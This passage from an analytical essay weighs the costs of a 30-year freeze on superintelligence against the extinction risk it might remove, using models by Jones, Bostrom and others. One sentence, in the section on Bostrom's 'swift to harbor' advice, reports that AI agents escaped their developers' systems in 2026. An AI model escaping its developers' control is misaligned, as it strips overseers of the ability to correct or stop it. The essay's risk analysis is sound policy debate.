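| Failure leads to a secret race | 10 | 0.4 | 8 | 13 | −1 |
| Extinction very likely without a freeze | 76 | 0.6 | 38 | 76 | 23 |

A low estimate of the danger and a low estimate of how much waiting would reduce it lead to almost the same conclusion, that the freeze would remove little risk. Someone who accepts a 10 per cent risk but shares Barnett's doubts about delay would expect a reduction well below one percentage point, close to what the superforecasters would expect.

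The freeze increases the risk of extinction when the expected harm from failure, (1 − p) × (F − N), is larger than the expected gain from success, p × (N − H). In the row with a secret race, the expected harm is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points and the expected gain is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points. With the same values of F, N and H, the freeze would reduce the risk only if it were more than 60 per cent likely to hold.

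## Weighing the losses against the lower risk

The break-even risk reduction is the fall in extinction probability, in percentage points, at which the expected benefit of a freeze equals the loss it causes. It equals the loss from the freeze divided by the loss from extinction, with both in the same unit. If the loss from the freeze is 1 per cent of the loss from extinction, the freeze is worthwhile when it lowers extinction risk by more than 1 percentage point.

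In the 30-year example, the cut in extinction risk needed to repay the freeze can be a few millionths of a percentage point or larger than the entire risk, depending on how much good AI would do if all went well and whether people who do not yet exist count.

### If AI's benefits are modest

The broad freeze brings forward about 56 million deaths in the smaller medical case, equal to 0.7 per cent of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive. If each of these deaths is as bad as a death in an extinction, the freeze has to lower extinction risk by 0.7 percentage points to break even. But people who die earlier because of the freeze lose about ten years each, while the average person would lose about 40 in an extinction. Measured in life-years, the loss is 560 million, compared with 328 billion in an extinction, so the break-even reduction falls to 0.17 percentage points.

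Comparing the lost output with the lives saved requires a monetary value for a life. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones divides the American value of a statistical life, $10 million, by annual consumption of $56,000 per person, which makes a life worth about 180 years of consumption. The freeze costs 0.8 of a year's output. If consumption falls in proportion, the freeze breaks even if it lowers extinction risk by 0.8 / 180, or about 0.4 percentage points.

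Lost output and lost life-years overlap little, so they can be added together, which gives a break-even of about 0.6 points of extinction risk. The break-even rises to about 0.8 points if the world needs 20 years after 2056 to catch up. Both figures are far below the 5 points that the freeze removes in the central case with full compliance.

The result depends heavily on the growth forecast. If AI would have raised world growth to 10 per cent a year from 2027, the freeze costs ten years of output and has to lower extinction risk by 5.6 percentage points to repay the loss. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* takes this larger view of the loss and compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. However, the AI that people would keep under a freeze already does far more than electrical equipment did in 1880.

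### What people would pay for safety

Jones reaches the value of 180 years while asking how much to spend on making AI safer. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3 per cent. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

How much of that to spend depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

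s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the extinction risk, *v* is the value of remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1 per cent for δ and 180 for *v*, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

The full model gives much larger numbers. Its baseline is a 1 per cent risk that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. None of these figures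 values future generations. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

The draft's 15.8 per cent looks too high by its own figures. Spending that share of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones lowers the value of a life to about 120 years of consumption when the catastrophe is ten years away, so that reduction in risk is worth only 0.4 of a year's consumption. The equation seems to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years. With both in the same unit, the best amount to spend on a 1 per cent risk is zero, because the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety. For the 10 per cent risk in the freeze example, the corrected equation gives 15.8 per cent again, so the case for heavy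 spending still holds if the danger is as large as supporters of a freeze believe.

Spending on safety is only a rough stand-in for a freeze. Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead and that money makes it safer, while a freeze gives up some of what AI would have produced. Spending can also stop when the next dollar is no longer worth it, but a freeze has to run for years before anyone knows whether it helped. In the corrected model with a 10 per cent risk, spending 1.6 years of income lowers the risk by 3.3 percentage points. The freeze lowers it by 5 points for 0.8 of a year's output, so it looks cheaper, but nobody has measured how effective either would be.

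### If AI could end ageing

The calculation is very different if superintelligence could keep people young. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive is already going to die. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. Their average remaining life is about 40 years. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, they would live for 1,400 years on average. Suppose that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability *x*. Launching gives people more expected years than never launching if

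(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. With a smaller medical gain the limit is much lower. If superintelligence raised remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The result also depends on everyone getting the treatment. A commenter on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that if only about 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400, average life expectancy would hardly change. If a tenth of humanity got the treatment, the average would be 176 years and the limit would be 77 per cent.

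A freeze is a delay, so the 97 per cent rule does not apply to it directly. In Bostrom's model, people die at a constant rate of 1/40 a year while they wait, so e^(−30/40) or 47 per cent of them are still alive after 30 years. If the freeze removed all risk, today's people could expect 21 years of life during the wait and another 661 afterwards (0.47 × 1,400), or 682 in total. Launching now would give them (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, where *x* is today's risk. The freeze is therefore better only if *x* is above 51 per cent.

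But a death rate of 1/40 implies about 205 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The model exaggerates early deaths because most people are fairly young and will die later than a constant rate implies. At 62 million deaths a year, about 23 per cent of people alive today would die during the freeze. A freeze that removed all extinction risk would be worthwhile if today's risk were above 21 per cent. The true threshold is probably a little higher, because the world's population is ageing.

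A delay is unlikely to remove all the risk. The next table shows how large today's risk must be for existing people to gain expected years from a delay that removes half of it.

| Delay | Die waiting, at Bostrom's rate | Risk needed | Die waiting, at 62 million a year | Risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5% | 4.7% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 5 years | 12% | 20% | 4% | 7% |
| 10 years | 22% | 35% | 8% | 13% |
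| 21 years | 41% | 56% | 16% | 25% |
| 30 years | 53% | 67% | 23% | 34% |

If today's risk is 10 per cent and superintelligence would let people live 1,400 years, a 30-year freeze is not worthwhile on the person-affecting view at either death rate. A five-year pause is worthwhile at 62 million deaths a year, but not at Bostrom's rate.

Matthew Barnett, the Mechanize co-founder who doubts that delay would make AI much safer, has made a simpler version of this argument. In his example, a ten-year pause would cut the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. About 680 million people, or 8.3 per cent of those alive, would die during those ten years, so an average person would lose far more from the pause than they would gain from the lower risk. The comparison assumes that, without the pause, AI would have prevented all those deaths from the first day.

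### When another year of waiting pays

If superintelligence would end most deaths, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly as long as it lowers the risk by more percentage points than the percentage of people who die that year. In the central case, the freeze halves a 10 per cent risk over 30 years, so the first year lowers it by only 0.23 percentage points, while about 0.8 per cent of people die. If safety research reduced the risk by a tenth each year, the first year would lower it by a full percentage point, and it would be best to wait almost five years.

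Bostrom's own results, which use the higher death rate, follow the same pattern. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months when the risk starts at 20 per cent and 9.4 years when it starts at 50 per cent. The longest waits suit a high risk that falls at a moderate pace, because a long wait is unnecessary if the risk falls very fast and useless if it falls very slowly.

Discounting favours longer waits because most of the benefit is years of life centuries from now. At 3 per cent a year, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent of its value each year, discounting at that rate changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years, about the length of the freeze. If life after superintelligence would also be much better, people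 lose more by waiting, which partly offsets the effect of discounting.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can test it. In the paper's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months after that point, then 25 per cent a year for another year, and slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause is never longer than 1.3 years. The paper's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which is nearly the opposite of a freeze that starts before anyone has built superintelligence.

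The advice assumes that researchers can study such a system without losing control of it, and that its developer can stop without being overtaken. AI agents escaped from their developers' systems in 2026, which makes the first assumption doubtful. Bostrom admits that the second is also weak, because the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals. He also says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

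Many readers objected to leaving out everyone not yet born. Bostrom replied in the comments that people should not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. Another commenter reran the model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their expected years to protect future generations. For a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for more than 1,000 years. The case for haste is therefore fragile if people care even a little about their descendants.

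### Growth or longer lives

A different model by Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), separates AI's effect on income from its effect on health. The paper compares a world without advanced AI, where consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, with one where it grows by 10 per cent but everyone might die at the start, and calculates the highest risk worth taking.

Whether the lower risk would repay the losses depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists represent with γ. By Jones's figures, at γ = 2 an average American has 6 units of well-being a year, and no amount of money could raise that above 7, so even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk of death. The value of a longer life has no such ceiling, because a second century is worth about as much as the first.

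| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In this model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones finds values of γ near or below 1 unappealing because at γ = 1 people would accept any risk short of certain death in return for infinite consumption.

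These limits also compare having AI with never having it. In a simple version of the freeze, the world grows by 2 per cent a year for 30 years and then launches AI at half the risk of launching it today. With γ = 2 and Jones's other inputs, if AI would only make people richer, the freeze is worthwhile when today's risk is above 4.7 per cent. If AI would also double their lifespans, today's risk must be above 19 per cent. The example's 10 per cent lies between the two, so in this model the case for the freeze depends on whether AI would greatly lengthen people's lives.

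A person could consistently expect great danger and modest medical benefits from the same AI, because a cure has to pass through trials, factories and hospitals, while an attack on humanity would not. But anyone who thinks superintelligence could overcome every practical obstacle to killing people needs to explain why it could not overcome many of the obstacles to curing them.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

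The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on the choice. Bostrom examined this view in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose almost none of the time people have to settle them, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a 30-year freeze would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by only 0.000003 percentage points.

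People can care about the future without going that far. Jones also counts one future generation the size of the present population, which triples the value of avoiding extinction. The reduction in extinction risk needed to make up for lost output in the modest case then falls from 0.4 percentage points to 0.14.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues against Bostrom that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over millions of years, and that people would not accept a devastating war merely because someone had calculated that it would benefit the distant future. Critics of Bostrom's newer paper answer that extinction is an exception, since it is easy to predict that a country with no people left will not recover, even though it is hard to predict how a housing law will affect the next century.

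The other objection is that AI might replace humanity without ending civilisation. The same essay calls this outcome an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but not an astronomical loss, because intelligence from Earth could still spread through space. Much of the value that Bostrom wanted to protect might survive if the AIs had lives worth living. But if they felt nothing, or spent the galaxy's resources on something worthless, the loss would be as great as in an ordinary extinction, and nobody knows which outcome is more likely.

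Concern for future people can favour taking the risk. Jones finds that with very little discounting, people should accept an extinction risk of over 90 per cent to halve the death rate, since every later generation would live twice as long. But Jones is again comparing AI now with no AI ever. A freeze would postpone longer lives, so later generations would still have them.

On the impersonal view, the losses from the freeze hardly matter, and the case for it depends almost entirely on whether it lowers or raises extinction risk. If a failed freeze led to a secret race and raised that risk by even a tiny amount, the same argument would count heavily against the freeze.

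### Would the same patients die anyway?

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that delaying superintelligence would lead to deaths if the technology were safe. But they expect superintelligence built now to kill everyone, including the patients it was supposed to save. They also reject the idea that the only choice is between AI's cures now and no cures ever. They say it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, and they want to take the time to build it properly.

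Their reply holds if they are right about the danger. If the risk is 76 per cent today and half that after 30 years, launching now gives existing people an average of 336 more years of life, while the freeze gives them 431, even at Bostrom's high death rate. Bostrom's method would therefore support the freeze for anyone who shared their estimate. If the risk is 10 per cent, the patients would survive nine times out of ten, and the reply is much weaker.

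They also say that researchers can still help the sick by developing gene therapy and cancer vaccines, and that AI built for a narrow purpose can assist them. But their own treaty would slow some of these AI tools, so their reply fits the narrow freeze better than it fits the treaty.

Their most unusual suggestion is to preserve dying people's brains in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If this worked and everyone used it, far fewer people would die permanently during the freeze. At 62 million deaths a year, being able to revive half of those who died would lower the level of present risk needed to justify a freeze that removed all risk from 21 per cent to 9 per cent. But nobody has revived a preserved human brain, and Bostrom notes that very few people sign up, though he thinks current methods might already be good enough. Without a large public programme, brain preservation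 would do little for most of those who died during a freeze.

### Who would bear the cost

Averaging the losses across the population obscures a conflict between generations. A typical American man of 25 has about a 4 per cent chance of dying before he is 45, so he loses little by waiting 20 years for a safer superintelligence. An 80-year-old would almost certainly die during the wait. If superintelligence could restore her health, launching it now would be in her interest at almost any risk. People of any age with fatal illnesses are in the same position.

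Some people give an 80-year-old's loss little weight because the person has already had a full life. Bostrom argues that this "full cup" view, as he calls it, confuses old age with the poor health that usually comes with it. In a 1998 study by Joel Tsevat and colleagues, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. But many older people care about their grandchildren and would accept a delay for their sake. Younger people may want superintelligence sooner for their parents' sake.

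Poorer people have more to gain from growth. At γ = 2, Jones's formula values a year of life at six years of consumption for the average American and at 2.5 for someone with half the income. The poorer person would therefore accept more than twice the risk for the same percentage rise in income. People in poor countries also tend to have fewer years left to live, even though their populations are younger. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch. That holds only if the worst-off would receive the benefits, and the companies that build superintelligence might not share them widely.

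If AI's benefits are modest, the losses shift to younger people. Few of today's 80-year-olds would lose anything, because the freeze would change little in its first years. Most of the 56 million early deaths would come in the 2040s and 2050s, among people who are now middle-aged.

Neither continued AI development nor a freeze has the consent of everyone it affects. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. Nobody has asked the families either. A freeze would make patients wait for treatments so that other people would be safer, and not all of those patients have agreed to wait. Still, governments would have to agree to a freeze, and voters in many countries could later remove those governments, a power they don't have over AI companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow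 the AI race* (2026) describes AI leaders who believe they cannot safely slow down on their own and are urging governments and rivals to restrain the whole field.

In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, a 2026 essay in The Atlantic, AI professor Emma Pierson writes that she hopes for delays in AI despite her own high risk of cancer. She carries a mutation that gives her a one in four chance of breast cancer by the age of 40, and at 35 she had her ovaries removed to lower her cancer risk. Amodei, once her mentor, predicts that AI could greatly reduce deaths from cancer. Pierson does not expect a cure soon, partly because cancer data are limited, and she thinks doctors and scientists have yet to make full use of the AI they already have.

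Her essay is good evidence that patients' interests differ. It is weaker evidence for a 30-year freeze, which she does not propose, and a patient with a year to live might disagree with her. Her doubts about a cure matter more to the calculation than her willingness to wait. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* likewise questions whether faster AI would save the people in the "invisible graveyard", the accelerationists' name for those who die because progress is too slow.

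### A broad freeze, a narrow freeze or a short pause

The table gives the break-even reduction in extinction risk, in percentage points, for three policies. The middle column is based on a 10 per cent risk today and 62 million deaths a year.

| Policy | Modest benefits | Lives of 1,400 years | Future generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad freeze, 30 years | 0.6 | More than the whole 10 | 0.000003 |
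| Narrow freeze, 30 years | 0.4 | More than the whole 10 | 0.000003 |
| Broad pause, 5 years | 0.03 | 3.2 | 0.0000005 |

Narrowing the freeze reduces the losses if AI's benefits are modest, because specialised tools would still provide some of those benefits. People who expect superintelligence to end ageing would lose just as much under a narrow freeze, because it also prevents superintelligence. Only a shorter delay would reduce the loss they expect.

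The losses from a five-year pause are small on every view. In the modest case, it would have to lower extinction risk by only about 0.1 percentage points to break even, even if the world took 20 years to recover. If such a pause could halve a 10 per cent risk, as Greenblatt believes a well-timed one could, it would remove 5 points, which would outweigh the losses even if superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years. The other 25 years of a broad freeze would then have to remove at least another 0.5 points to break even in the modest case, and no further reduction in risk could make up for their losses if lives of 1,400 years were available at the end of the pause.

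People can also lose more from a short pause in AI-driven growth than they gain in safety. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause was worthwhile only if extra consumption kept much of its value as people grew richer, and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9 per cent. The model leaves out any value that people place on humanity's survival beyond their discounted welfare.

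Some proposed delays fall between five and 30 years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, which would be a ten-year delay if it would otherwise arrive in 2030. For people who expect to live 1,400 years, a ten-year delay that halved the risk would be worthwhile only if today's risk were above about 13 per cent. In the modest case, the delay would need to reduce the risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point.
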